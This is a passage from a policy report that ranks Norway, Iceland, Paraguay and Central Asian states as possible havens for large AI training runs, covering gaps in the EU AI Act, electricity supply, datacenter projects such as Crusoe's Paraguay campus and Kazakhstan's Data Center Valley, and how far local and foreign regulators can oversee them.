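Suppose a developer rents a datacenter hall in Narvik, trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and sends the trained model to another continent. The AI Act does not currently apply if neither the model nor its output reaches the EU, because Norway counts as a third country, like Paraguay. The more important question is whether that would change once Norway adopted the Act.

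Training a model in Norway or Iceland probably would not by itself bring it under the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Those duties depend on placing a model on the market, which means supplying it there for the first time as part of a commercial activity. That market will include Norway and Iceland once the Act is part of the EEA Agreement, but training a model in a country does not count as supplying it there, and the location of the chips is not one of the grounds on which the Act applies.

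The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Separate exclusions cover systems and models developed solely for scientific research, and research and testing before release. These provisions let a company experiment without completing the paperwork for a product, but they also protect a developer who never intends to release anything.

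This gap has two limits. According to the Act's preamble, a developer who builds a model into its own product and sells that product in Europe has also placed the model on the market. The preamble exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Act can also apply when an AI system's output is used in the EU, as in BAHR's example of a Norwegian fund manager whose system helps make investment decisions for an EU fund.

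| Use of a model trained in Narvik | Does the Act apply now? | Once it is in the EEA Agreement and Norwegian law? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sells it in the EU | Yes | Yes |
| The developer sells it only in Norway | No, unless its output is used in the EU | Yes |
| The developer sells it only outside Europe | No | Probably not |
| The developer keeps it outside Europe for research | No | Probably not |
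| The developer keeps it outside Europe but sells its output to EU customers | Probably | Probably |

The Act can arguably be read more broadly, as covering some training runs still in progress, because the duty to notify the Commission about a model above 10²⁵ FLOP can arise before training ends. But this duty falls on providers, and a company that never places the model on the market is hard to describe as one. The notification rule would therefore help a supervisor with developers who plan to sell in Europe, but other developers could train such a model without notifying the Commission.

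The same gap exists in Germany and France. If it made Norway a haven, every EU member state with enough chips would be one too. A regulator worried about secret training runs would do better to ask the EU for a duty that applies from the start of training than to treat Norway as a special case.

### Other laws that apply at the site

Tung said the delay did not leave AI unregulated, because privacy, criminal and copyright law still apply to its development. Of these, privacy law gives regulators the most power. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has been part of the EEA Agreement since 2018, and it covers companies established in Norway or Iceland that process personal data for foreign customers. Most large collections of training text contain personal data. The national data protection authorities can demand records, impose fines and order a company to stop processing, but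 they could not stop a training run just because the model was dangerous.

Since 2025, Norwegian datacenter operators have had to register with Nkom and report who owns the site and what services it provides. The Digital Security Act also covers digital infrastructure and cloud services. It requires operators of essential services to protect their systems and register with the National Security Authority, as Simonsen Vogt Wiig's *The Digital Security Act and the Digital Security Regulations* explains. These laws help the government locate datacenters and help keep them running, but they do not require operators to find out what their customers are training.

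Energy law gives both governments influence over a datacenter before it opens. A large Norwegian datacenter needs a grid connection from Statnett, the national grid operator, and usually a licence for its high-voltage equipment. In Iceland, a developer that needs a new power plant must also wait for the plant's permits. In 2025, Norway also announced plans to temporarily ban new datacenters that mine cryptocurrency with the most power-intensive methods. The plan shows that the government is willing to judge datacenters by how they use scarce electricity, though a mining ban would not restrict AI training.

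### Scoring the two countries

Iceland and Norway get the same marks for local regulation, and the marks depend on the customer once the Act arrives.

| Part of the local score | Late 2026 | With the Act, for a model sold in Europe | With the Act, for a model never offered there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage of training | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Inspection and punishment | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Cooperation with other states | 2 | 2 | 2 |

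The inspection score is 1 because the data protection authorities have strong but narrow powers. The cooperation score is 2 because both countries have long worked with EU regulators, though Iceland's record has blemishes. The EFTA Surveillance Authority has pursued Iceland for failing to give EEA rules priority when they conflict with other Icelandic law. The foreign minister expects the authority to drop the case if parliament passes a bill to address this (Olgeirsson, 2026, *Telur ESA falla frá málsókn ef Alþingi samþykkir frumvarpið*). Until the bill passes, a later Icelandic statute could weaken the AI Act's rules even after Iceland has adopted them.

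Neither country has an AI law in force yet, so both meet the literal definition of a compute haven. They are still poor choices for a developer trying to escape oversight, because American companies control much of the relevant capacity and both governments would probably help a foreign regulator. At Narvik, a suspicious regulator could question Microsoft as the user, Nscale as the owner and the Norwegian authorities. Both countries should stay in the ranking with their current marks, which should be revised when the Joint Committee adopts the Act and again when each parliament passes its own law.

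## Paraguay: hydropower surplus under new claims

Paraguay is an obvious candidate because it has long had rights to far more hydropower than it uses and, unlike Iceland and Norway, is not due to come under a European AI law. But in October 2026, the state electricity company, ANDE, had requests for 6,000 MW from AI datacenters and only 750 MW to offer them, according to *ANDE crea por resolución tarifa para centros de IA y fija requisitos* (Bogarín, 2026).

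### Sharing Itaipú with Brazil

Most of Paraguay's electricity comes from Itaipú, a dam on the Paraná River that it owns jointly with Brazil. The dam has 20 units of 700 MW each. A 1973 treaty gives each country half of the output. A country that doesn't need its whole half has to cede the rest to the other and can't sell it to anyone else. Brazil has about thirty times as many people as Paraguay and has taken most of the Paraguayan half since the dam opened. Paraguay has a similar arrangement with Argentina for Yacyretá, a smaller dam downstream.

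According to *Las electro intensivas* (Canese and Canese, 2026), Brazil pays about $50 per MWh for the power Paraguay cedes, and Argentina pays $40. Both authors are former deputy energy ministers who campaign for higher prices. Roughly $40 of Brazil's $50 is the dam's tariff, which covers its costs, so Paraguay earns only about $10 per MWh. A datacenter that pays close to $50 can therefore look like a reasonable customer to the Paraguayan government, even though that price is low by world standards.

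The treaty's financial terms are in its Annex C, which came up for revision in 2023, after 50 years. The two governments have missed several deadlines for a new version. In 2024 they fixed the dam's tariff through 2026. They also agreed in principle that from 2027 the tariff would cover only operating costs and Paraguay could sell its share of the power on Brazil's open market. A lower tariff would make power cheaper for ANDE, but access to the Brazilian market would give Paraguay a more profitable alternative to supplying datacenters. Any Paraguayan price forecast beyond 2026 is therefore provisional until both countries ratify a new Annex C.

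### How fast the surplus is shrinking

Itaipú supplied Paraguay with a record 25.5 TWh (approximately) in 2025, 26% more than in 2024. National consumption rose by 12.5% in 2025 after an 18.5% rise in 2024, according to The Asunción Times' *Peak Summer! Paraguay's National Grid Reaches All-Time High For Electricity Demand*. Growth sped up again in early 2026. The Asunción Times' *Paraguays Electricity Consumption Rises By 17.5% In First Quarter Of 2026* reports that March consumption was 27% higher than a year earlier. The increase averaged about 935 MW over the month, more than three times what the largest signed AI project could draw.

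Itaipú has generated between about 66 and 84 TWh a year since 2021. In a year with 70 TWh, Paraguay's half would be 35 TWh, leaving 9.5 TWh if the country used as much as it did in 2025. A new load of 286 MW, the size of that signed project, would use 2.5 TWh a year at full capacity, or about a quarter of the remainder. A load of 1,000 MW, which Paraguay has discussed with Taiwan, would use 8.8 TWh, or more than 90% of the remainder, and the two loads together would exceed it.

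The result is less favourable at the hour of highest demand. Demand reached a record 5,752 MW on the afternoon of January 26, 2026. Itaipú normally runs no more than 18 of its 20 units at once, so Paraguay can count on about 6,300 MW from it, plus about 1,550 MW from its half of Yacyretá and 210 MW from its own small Acaray dam. The total is 8,060 MW when water is plentiful. Holding back 700 MW in case a unit fails leaves 7,360 MW for customers. The table subtracts the summer peak from that figure, assuming the peak grows either at the rate in ANDE's 2021 plan or at the faster rate at which consumption grew in 2025.

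| January | Surplus at 4.9% growth (MW) | Surplus at 12.5% growth (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1,608 | 1,608 |
| 2027 | 1,327 | 889 |
| 2028 | 1,033 | 80 |
| 2029 | 724 | −830 |
| 2030 | 400 | |
| 2031 | 61 | |

These figures are rough, but the faster rate gives 889 MW for the coming summer, close to the 750 MW that ANDE says it has. It is also consistent with Canese and Canese's forecast that the surplus will end by 2030, and possibly as early as 2028. ANDE's 2021 plan put the date around 2039. Paraguay therefore fails the five-year test for a firm surplus at the recent growth rate and barely passes at the slower one.

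The biggest uncertainty is cryptocurrency mining, which accounts for much of the recent growth. Miners and some small AI datacenters buy power under a special tariff that ANDE had said would end on December 31, 2027, with no extension. They want ten-year contracts instead (Bogarín, 2026, *Grandes consumidores de energía piden reglas claras hasta 2037*). If ANDE refuses and the mines close, it could resell their power to AI companies. At peak demand, this would free less than the mines' total capacity, because they already reduce their use then to leave power for homes and factories.

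New power plants could also help. Paraguay has begun to let private companies generate renewable electricity (The Asunción Times, *Paraguay Opens Renewable Energy Market To Private Investment*). But Canese and Canese estimate that solar power with batteries would cost about $100 per MWh at best, so a datacenter that relied on it would lose Paraguay's main advantage.

### Decree 5306 and its repeal

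President Santiago Peña issued Decree 5306 in January 2026 to attract AI companies with a special electricity tariff. According to the Asunción Times' *Paraguay Launches Preferential AI Electricity Rates*, the tariff was open to large operators in AI, high-performance computing and cloud services, but not to cryptocurrency miners. Applicants had to submit a plan for using local goods, services and labour. A commission from the industry and technology ministries, on which ANDE had no seat, decided who qualified.

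The decree set separate rates for customers connected at 500, 220, 66 and 23 kilovolts (kV). Customers at higher voltages need less of the local network, so they usually pay less. The rates were in dollars and could run for up to 15 years, with an annual adjustment that gave equal weight to US producer and consumer prices. Each month, customers had to keep their average use to at least 80% of their peak, which suits a datacenter that runs around the clock. A companion measure, Decree 5307, offered similar terms to producers of hydrogen and other fuels.

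Peña replaced both decrees in April with decrees 5860 and 5861, under which customers at 220 kV would have paid $25 to $45 per MWh, according to Canese and Canese. The government withdrew the whole scheme on June 9 (Bogarín, 2026, *Peña deja sin efecto decretos de energía*). The 15-year guarantee described in a law firm's summary from early 2026 therefore no longer exists.

Atome, a hydrogen company, asked ANDE for a fixed price of $30 per MWh in November 2025, and Decree 5307 gave it an equivalent rate two months later. After the decree was repealed, Paraguay faced the threat of a claim at the World Bank's centre for investment disputes, according to *Cronología de un decreto a medida* (Bogarín, 2026). Developers can read this episode as a warning about political risk. It also matters to regulators, because the threat may make the government hesitate to impose new AI duties on another foreign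 investor.

In October, ANDE issued its own resolution creating a new tariff group for AI datacenters. Prices are again in dollars, but applicants must meet technical and financial requirements. The 15-year term remained in an individual contract.

### One power contract and two looser plans

ANDE agreed in October 2026 to supply up to 286 MW to an AI campus for 15 years at $48.91 per MWh, according to *Paraguay AI Hub Gets 286 MW Power Contract* (The Rio Times, 2026). The campus belongs to Araico, a Paraguayan energy and infrastructure developer, and its first big tenant is Crusoe, the American cloud company that also rents out GPUs in Iceland. *Araico y Crusoe usarán energía de Itaipú para un centro de IA* (Ríos, 2026) reports that the industry minister, Marco Riquelme, gave the starting price as $48 per MWh at 220 kV, rising each year by 2.5% or by US inflation. ANDE says 286 of its 750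 spare megawatts will go to a project called Kuntur, which is almost certainly this campus because the amount is the same.

Crusoe plans to open the first phase beside an Itaipú substation in mid-2027. ServerNews' *Crusoe построит 106-МВт ЦОД в Парагвае совместно с Araico* (2026) reports that IT power should later grow to 106 MW and eventually to about 208 MW. With Epoch AI's overhead factor of 1.4, 208 MW of IT power needs 291 MW in total, so the contract is the right size for Crusoe's full plan. At the efficiency of Colossus 2, chips drawing 106 MW could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about four weeks, or about two weeks at 208 MW.

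Araico wants to build a 1.3 GW campus called Iguazu AI City, and the contract covers only 22% of that. The company has announced a $12 billion investment, which would pay for about 316 MW of IT power at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. That is more than the contract can supply but only about a third of the full campus's planned IT power. ServerNews lists the venture capital firm Founders Fund, the private-sector arm of the Inter-American Development Bank, and the US government's International Development Finance Corporation among the partners and investors.

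A mid-2027 opening would come only eight or nine months after the announcement, compared with Carnegie's estimate of 22 months for the United Arab Emirates. The gap is mostly because the project was announced after work at the site had begun. According to Bogarín (2026), in *Araico pagaría a la ANDE US$ 45 MWh*, Araico also said in September that a 6 MW stage would start in December. That electricity could be for construction, so it should not be counted as operating AI capacity without evidence of chips. If the 6 MW stage were a full hall of modern chips, it could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten weeks.

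The plans with Taiwan and X8 Cloud, a Los Angeles startup, are much less certain. Peña announced in Taipei in May 2026 that the two governments would each pay half the cost of a large AI centre, according to The Rio Times. Canese and Canese expect the centre to need 1,000 MW, but ANDE would have only 464 MW left after supplying Crusoe's site. X8 Cloud signed an agreement with ANDE in 2025 for what it called the largest AI infrastructure in Latin America. Baxtel's *X8 Cloud* lists planned spending of up to $50 billion over 30 years, with a first phase in 2026.

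| Project | What the parties have signed | What they have only announced |
|---|---|---|
| Crusoe and Araico | A 15-year contract for up to 286 MW; a partnership between the companies | 208 MW of IT power; the rest of the 1.3 GW campus; $12 billion of investment |
| Paraguay and Taiwan | A memorandum of understanding | Equal funding; a site using 1,000 MW |
| X8 Cloud | A preliminary agreement with ANDE | Up to $50 billion over 30 years |

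### Whether the price is too low

Critics attacked the decrees as soon as they appeared. Pedro Ferreira, a former technical manager at ANDE, said the new rates were much lower than those for other industries that create jobs, and warned of hidden subsidies and worse service. Victorio Oxilia, an energy specialist, thought courting large customers could make sense if long-term tariffs covered both current costs and future investment. MercoPress' *Paraguay courts AI data centers and green hydrogen with discounted power rates* (2026) reports both views, along with nationwide protests in early February by ANDE's workers. Their union objected that ministries would choose the customers while ANDE had to guarantee the price. A blackout that month added to doubts that the grid could carry more load.

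In June, four ANDE unions announced that they would challenge the April decrees as unconstitutional (Tandé, *Gremios de la ANDE anuncian acción de inconstitucionalidad contra decretos del Ejecutivo*, 2026). The government withdrew the decrees three days later. Félix Sosa, then ANDE's president, denied having threatened to resign and said a technical analysis had persuaded Peña to withdraw the decrees (Última Hora, *¿Por qué derogaron los decretos eléctricos para “industrias convergentes”?*, 2026). The unions' challenge and the analysis may both have influenced the decision, since the unions and the company's engineers were making much the same argument about costs.

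The October contract revived the dispute. Two campaign groups complained that $48.91 was still below ANDE's technical cost and predicted that other customers' bills would rise sharply from 2030, according to *Denuncian que ANDE fijó a Araico/Crusoe una tarifa fija por 15 años* (Bogarín, 2026). Mercedes Canese, who belongs to one of the groups, and Ricardo Canese calculate the technical cost as $85.50 per MWh at 220 kV. They start from the $50 that Brazil pays and add transmission, power losses, general expenses and the 8% return on invested capital that ANDE's founding law requires.

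On their figure, the contract would cost ANDE about $92 million a year at full load. But the $50 is what Brazil would pay for the power, and ANDE buys it for roughly $40. Using $40 reduces the technical cost to about $75 and the annual loss to about $67 million. The contract price would also rise. If it grew by 2.5% a year, it would reach about $69 in the contract's fifteenth year. Araico has said in its own defence that it will end up paying more than $70. At 2.5% a year, though, the price would still be below $75 when the contract ended.

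Canese and Canese's best-known estimate is much less useful. It puts the cost to Paraguay of cheap tariffs for 2,250 MW of intensive users at $26 billion over 15 years. If those users ran at full load, this would be about $89 per MWh, more than the full technical cost. The estimate assumes that the country could otherwise sell the power at a high market price or would have to buy replacement power at one, so it measures an opportunity cost under favourable assumptions rather than money ANDE would pay out.

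The government argues that using more of the country's electricity at home supports development. Sosa welcomed January's record demand as a sign that Paraguay was using its share of the dams' power instead of exporting it. Officials also argued that large investors need stable prices for many years. But datacenters are a weak example of development through electricity because they employ few people once running. At $48.91 per MWh, ANDE would earn about $9 per MWh over the dam's current tariff, before transmission costs. That is slightly less than Paraguay gets for ceding the same power to Brazil, so the benefit to the country would have to come from taxes, local contracts and later price increases.

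ANDE's secrecy about the contract made the argument worse. *Araico y Crusoe usarán energía de Itaipú para un centro de IA* (Bogarín, 2026) reports that the US State Department announced the Crusoe project when ANDE had released nothing about the contract, and that ANDE's president, Miguel Báez, did not answer questions from the newspaper ABC Color. The volume, price and term became public within days. To rank Paraguay, the analyst also needs to know whether ANDE may interrupt the supply in a dry year, how much Araico must pay for power it doesn't use, and whether Araico can transfer the contract to another company.

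Cheap power alone is unlikely to attract commercial developers, because a three-month delay would cost them more than they would save, and a second large customer might wait years for power. The existing mines are more relevant to an actor that can tolerate interruptions. According to Bogarín, the mining industry says it could multiply its contracted power within 18 months if it had longer contracts.

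### Operating chips, cables and local law

Paraguay has very little operating AI capacity. The mining company Hive has a site near Yguazú and offers a cloud service called Buzz from a site near Asunción, according to ServerNews. The telecoms company Tigo and a few smaller firms run ordinary datacenters. No public figure for AI chips in the country suggests more than a few megawatts, so Paraguay's entry for December 2026 should be close to zero operating capacity, with Crusoe's first phase under construction. Several other large sites are cryptocurrency mines, which count only as grid connections, as in other countries.

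Internet traffic leaves Paraguay by land. One set of routes crosses into Brazil near Itaipú and continues to subsea cables on the Atlantic coast around Santos and Rio de Janeiro. The other crosses into Argentina and reaches the sea at Las Toninas, south of Buenos Aires. Paraguay easily passes the test for training. It can probably also pass the stricter test for inference if the operator buys capacity through both neighbours and the two routes are separate all the way from the site to the border.

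Distance limits which customers the site can serve well. São Paulo is roughly 1,000 km away by cable, but Florida is about 10,000 km farther, so a round trip to a user there takes at least 110 milliseconds. Telecompaper's *Crusoe to build first AI cloud facility in Paraguay with Araico* says the site will serve American cloud customers as well as the region. The delay makes it a poor choice for the American customers' voice assistants.

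Paraguay appears to have no AI law in force. Members of Congress have proposed regulating AI, but bills don't count toward the score until they become law. The country adopted a general data protection law only in late 2025, so its supervisor has had little time to build a record. Decree 5306 would not have changed the score even if it had survived, because it imposed economic conditions on AI companies but no safety duties.

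| Part of the local score | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of training | 0 | No AI law |
| Inspection and punishment | 0 | No authority with a working mandate over training |
| Cooperation with other states | 1 | Paraguay has signed a US-led declaration on AI supply chains |

The declaration is part of Pax Silica, a US initiative to secure the minerals, energy and chips that AI needs. Paraguay became its 26th signatory on October 23, 2026, according to IANS's *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026). The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls trustworthy AI systems essential to security and prosperity, but the initiative is mainly about supply. Paraguay's signature is good evidence that it would help the US trace a shipment of chips, but much weaker evidence that it would help the UK or the EU find out what someone was training.

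ANDE can see how much electricity a site uses and can disconnect it. A sudden jump in a former mine's use at peak hours would be a useful warning that someone had replaced its machines. But ANDE's business is selling electricity, and it has no duty to ask what its customers compute.

### Can a site that Washington promotes be a haven?

The US government has been closely involved in the Crusoe project. Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau led a business delegation to the signing, according to InfoNegocios' *Crusoe y Araico preparan un megaproyecto de IA* (2026), and toured the dam with Peña, according to Da Ré's *Landau destaca “la fuerza del poderoso río Paraná” ante anuncio de inversión* (2026). An American company will run the chips, and the US government's development bank is among the project's backers, so Washington could probably get information about this site as easily as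 about any other.

Whether that makes the site well supervised depends on what the information is for. The table scores how far foreign law reaches Crusoe's planned datacenter for three kinds of customer, on the earlier scale from 0 (foreign law does not apply) to 2 (another state can enforce it).

| Customer | Chips | Operator | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a Chinese parent | 2 | 2 | 2 if it sells the model in Europe |
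| British developer with European customers | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Private group in a country outside Group D that keeps the model to itself | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The site would be a poor haven for the Chinese company, because Crusoe would risk its chip supply and its US business if it ignored US licensing rules. Anyone under US sanctions would face the same problem.

The private group is a harder case. US authorities could demand Crusoe's records, which is why the operator column has a 2. But no general federal law requires safety tests before or during training, so the records might show a lawful run. The group would have roughly as much freedom at this site as at a datacenter in Texas. A regulator who considers the lack of a US training law a serious gap has to count Crusoe's site as part of it.

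Other governments would be in a weaker position than the US government. A European or British regulator concerned about a customer in Paraguay would have no Paraguayan supervisor to contact, so it would have to approach Crusoe or the US government. The US government would then be judging a complaint about a project it had promoted and helped to finance. Despite that conflict of interest, it might still help, particularly if the customer also looked dangerous to the United States. It might be less helpful if the complaint concerned an American developer's safety practices.

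Some companies advertise US law as an attraction. *X8 Cloud Plans AI Data Center in Paraguay* (Oladimeji, 2025) reports that the company's founder promised Brazilian customers "AI infrastructure under US jurisdiction". Those customers could move from Brazilian rules to US ones by using a site across the border. Brazil's government may therefore come to see Paraguay as a haven from Brazilian law, even if the US government regards it as a model partner.

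Judged only by Paraguay's own rules, Crusoe's site is a compute haven, but its American operator makes it a poor choice for anyone hiding from the United States. A locally owned hall on the same grid would be more worrying. If a mining company replaced its machines with AI chips and rented them to the private group, the operator score could fall to 0, and neither Paraguay nor the United States would have a rule against the training run. Paraguay's unusual number of large grid connections makes this easier than in most countries, so a regulator should watch the mines at least as closely as Crusoe's campus.

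## Central Asia: coal, hydropower and winter shortages

Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan get most of their electricity from hydropower, but both run short in winter, when rivers are low and people heat their homes with electricity. The region's largest AI project is in Kazakhstan and will run on coal. Uzbekistan relies mainly on natural gas. Turkmenistan also has plenty of gas, but an analyst can leave it aside for now because it has no known AI datacenter project and its internet is among the most restricted in the world.

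### Data Center Valley

Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, announced Data Center Valley in January 2026. The site is beside GRES-1, a Soviet-era coal plant, and a few kilometres from the north-eastern mining city of Ekibastuz. Bagdat Mussin, chair of the state-controlled telecoms company Kazakhtelecom, says the country is turning Ekibastuz coal into digital export revenue, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Data Center Valley*.

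The government has changed the schedule twice since June. Interfax's *Kazakhstan to launch first Data Center Valley facility in H1 2027* (2026) gives the June schedule, the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov Reviews Progress of Data Center Valley Project in Pavlodar Region* gives the August one, and Kemelova's *Kazakhstan’s Data Center Valley Targets 1 GW Capacity by 2029* (2026) gives the latest.

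| Plan as of | First building | Later buildings |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 125 MW in the first half of 2027 | 125 MW in 2028 |
| August 2026 | 50 MW in June 2027 | No dates given |
| November 2026 | 68 MW in the second quarter of 2027 | 164 MW in the third quarter of 2027 and 72 MW in the fourth |

The first phase is now 304 MW, but the work seems to be running late. In August, the government expected the main buildings of the first datacenter to be standing by the end of December, but in early November crews were still laying its foundations. Excavation for the second building, which the American company Firebird will use, was 70% complete. Kemelova describes no work on the third. The ranking should therefore count 232 MW as under construction and the other 72 MW as announced.

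Reaching 1 GW by 2029 would take nearly all the deals the government is now discussing. It has preliminary agreements with Gaw Capital, Boosteroid and Firebird for another 480 MW and is negotiating with Aleria, Energy Capital Global and China Energy for 240 MW. With the first phase, these total 1,024 MW.

The main attraction for investors is electricity at about $25 per MWh, according to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan’s Power Deficit Complicates Its AI Ambitions*. That is half the price in Paraguay's contract with Araico. Compared with the US price of $75, it would save a 100 MW site about $44 million a year, enough to offset roughly five months of delay. In return, investors would sign contracts of 10 to 20 years and pay for the capacity they reserve whether or not they use it.

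### The Firebird deal and the chips

Firebird builds AI datacenters with support from Nvidia. In June 2026, it signed agreements with Kazakhstan that the government values at $10 billion, covering 100,000 GPUs. Most of that sum was covered by a memorandum rather than committed, according to *Kazakhstan signs $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird* (Stan, 2026). The first phase was worth about $5 billion, including $1 billion from Kazakhtelecom. The companies also signed a binding term sheet on how they would work together. Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan, Firebird Ink $10 Billion AI Deal With Nvidia Support* reports that Firebird's Kazakh subsidiary will finance and obtain the computing equipment, while Kazakhtelecom supplies power, cooling and network links.

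It is unclear who will rent the chips. Firebird says it has guaranteed contracts with global companies, but nobody had publicly named a major customer when Madec wrote *Can Kazakhstan Power Its AI Ambitions?* (August 2026). Tokayev has said that Amazon and the Emirati company G42 are joining the project, but not what either will do.

The US export licence is better evidence that the project is real. It allows Firebird to export 45,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs to Kazakhstan, according to ServerNews' *Казахстан расширит мощности ИИ ЦОД на чипах NVIDIA* (2026). At about 2 kW each, the GPUs would draw 90 MW, well within the building's 164 MW. They would have the computing power of roughly 110,000 H100s and could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month.

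Firebird has also built a similar but smaller site in Armenia, which opened in August 2026 with 6,144 Nvidia B200 GPUs on 15 MW. Nvidia said the site took just over six months to go from plan to operation, according to The Next Web. But the building at Ekibastuz is eleven times larger, and Firebird has promised to expand the Armenian site to 300 MW by the end of 2027, so the two projects will compete for its money and engineers.

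Very few chips are running in Kazakhstan today. Kazakhtelecom has installed 400 Nvidia H200s and 480 B300s in Astana and Almaty, ServerNews reports. A company in the G42 group helped build the government's own supercomputer, Alem.Cloud. It has 64 H200 servers, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 100 supercomputers in the world*, which would mean 512 GPUs at the usual eight per server. Trend reported in June that the sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, also planned to open a B300 cluster in October at Kosshy, just outside Astana. This may be the same cluster as Kazakhtelecom's 480 B300s, so adding it to the total could count those chips twice.

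Together, the installed chips equal about 2,100 H100s and draw around 3 MW including cooling. Even if someone could link them all, the chips would take about five months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and more than four years to perform 10²⁶.

Kazakhtelecom plans to install a little over 2,000 more GPUs at and around Ekibastuz in 2027. These would draw only about 4 MW, while the two buildings outside Firebird's share have a combined 140 MW. Most of that capacity has no publicly announced chips. It deserves more regulatory attention than Firebird's building because the tenants could come from anywhere and the operator may not be American.

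### The Kazakh power balance

Kazakhstan generated a record 123.1 TWh in 2025 and used 124.6 TWh. It covered the 1.5 TWh gap with imports, mainly from Russia. The full 1 GW campus would use about 8.8 TWh a year, almost six times the gap. The 304 MW first phase would use about 2.7 TWh.

Kazakhstan's electricity demand peaked at 17.724 GW on December 18, 2025, according to Kemelova's *Kazakhstan’s Data Center Ambitions Come Down to Power and Water* (2026). The country's coal, gas and large hydropower plants have a combined capacity of 23.3 GW, well above that peak, but many of them are old and spend time under repair. In November 2026, the energy minister put equipment wear at 52% for power plants and 65.7% for electricity networks, and presented these figures as an improvement.

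Nabi Aitzhanov, chairman of the national grid operator KEGOC, forecast that Kazakhstan would move into electricity surplus in 2028 and have 2.8 GW to spare in 2029, even with Data Center Valley running. *Kazakhstan Expects Electricity Surplus Despite Data Center Valley Project, Officials Say* (Kemelova, 2026) also gives a forecast surplus of about 5 GW for 2035.

The forecast depends on a great deal of construction. The government plans to add 13.3 GW by the end of 2029, 7.4 GW from conventional plants and 5.9 GW from renewables, according to Xinhua's *Kazakhstan to add 13.3 GW of new power generation capacity by 2029* (2026). That would increase the country's capacity by half in little more than three years. If 2.8 GW of the conventional plants opened late, the surplus would disappear. The GRES-3 coal plant at Ekibastuz is almost that large, at 2,640 MW, and its units are due to open one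 by one between 2029 and 2032. The first nuclear plant won't help because it is not due until 2035, The Times of Central Asia reports.

The outlook is less optimistic if recent growth continues. Consumption rose by 3.8% in 2025 and generation by 4.4%. At those rates, Kazakhstan would have 1.6 TWh to spare in 2029 without Data Center Valley and would be about 7 TWh short with the full campus. The Energy Ministry told Madec that the economy was growing faster than the country could build and modernise power plants. The ministry had also left all AI datacenters out of its 2026 electricity forecast and planned to include them only from 2027, the year the first one should open.

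A national shortage would not necessarily stop one datacenter. A 100 MW site would add less than 0.6% to the winter peak, and the government could supply it first and leave other customers to absorb the shortage. Zhakyp Khairushev of Atameken, the national business chamber, told Orda.kz that spare capacity at one power plant does not mean the whole system has a surplus. Khairushev thinks datacenters should pay for the backup capacity and network upgrades they need, so that the cost does not fall on households and existing businesses.

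As a partial solution, the government has proposed that investors who build or expand a power plant could send up to 70% of the new capacity to large customers but must leave 30% for the national grid. But the published terms for Data Center Valley do not require its tenants to pay for new plants, so the early buildings will rely mostly on existing plants.

Kazakhstan has cut off large computing sites before. Cryptocurrency miners moved there in large numbers in 2021, after China banned mining, and in January 2022 KEGOC disconnected them to protect other customers. A $10 billion project with the president's backing would probably get better treatment. But Kazakhstan fails the test for a firm surplus today and will pass it in 2029 only if most of the new plants open on time. It could already supply 100 MW for most hours of the year to an actor that can tolerate interruptions.

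### What the Kazakh AI law requires

Kazakhstan's AI law took effect on January 18, 2026, according to EY (2025). Khamidullina describes it as the first dedicated AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union, a customs union that also includes Russia, Belarus, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan. Under the law, owners classify their own AI systems as minimal, medium or high risk, based on how much harm would follow if the system failed or stopped working.

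The law bans creating or operating systems that, for example, manipulate people's behaviour, score individuals on their social conduct or, with some exceptions, read emotions without consent. It requires owners to manage risks throughout a system's life, keep documentation and label synthetic images, audio and text.

The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers training in only a few places. Developers may not train on a work if its author has forbidden this in machine-readable form, and they must use datasets for lawful purposes defined in advance. An audit must examine the training data, but the law requires an audit only when an owner wants a system included on an official list of trusted high-risk systems. The law sets no compute threshold and does not require developers to test models for dangerous abilities or notify anyone before a large training run.

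It is not entirely clear how the law applies to large models, because it defines an AI model as software for "specialized tasks", which describes a chatbot's underlying model poorly. The law also recognises "local" systems, which an owner trains and runs on its own infrastructure without a connection to public networks. This category exists mainly for restricted data, but it shows that lawmakers did not consider training a model in isolation suspicious. The general duties on safety and risk could still apply to a very capable model, but their effect would depend on how the regulator interprets them.

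That regulator is the Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development, which has little reason to look for problems in datacenters it is also trying to fill. The ministry promotes Data Center Valley and signed one of the agreements with Firebird. Its minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, expects the project to bring in up to $3.1 billion a year in exports.

Kazakhstan's penalties are also weak. Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence* describes fines for failing to disclose AI-generated content and for harm caused by AI. An individual pays 64,875 tenge (about $140) for a first offence. Companies pay more, but the fines are not aimed at undeclared training runs.

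Kazakhstan gets 1 for coverage of training because its law applies to development without singling out large models. It also gets 1 for inspection and punishment, and 1 for cooperation. It joined the US-backed Pax Silica initiative in June 2026. Three weeks later, it was among the 29 founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Data Center Valley*. Tokayev called there for common standards for testing AI systems. Membership of both groups gives foreign regulators contacts in Kazakhstan, but there is no record so far of Kazakhstan acting on a request about a training run.

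The government is preparing a "data embassy" scheme that could weaken even this limited oversight. Foreign states could keep data in Kazakhstan while retaining full legal sovereignty over it. The scheme is for storage, and the government has not said whether it would operate at Ekibastuz. If it were extended to AI chips, a foreign government could train a model in Kazakhstan at a site that Kazakh inspectors had no right to enter.

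### Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan: power in the wrong season

Kyrgyz households pay roughly $16 per MWh for electricity, and businesses pay around $35. Tajik households pay roughly $35, and Tajikistan's aluminium smelter has long had a special low rate. These prices do not cover the full cost of supply, and both governments are raising them in stages. A datacenter might not get these prices. Kyrgyzstan, for instance, charges cryptocurrency miners well above the ordinary business rate.

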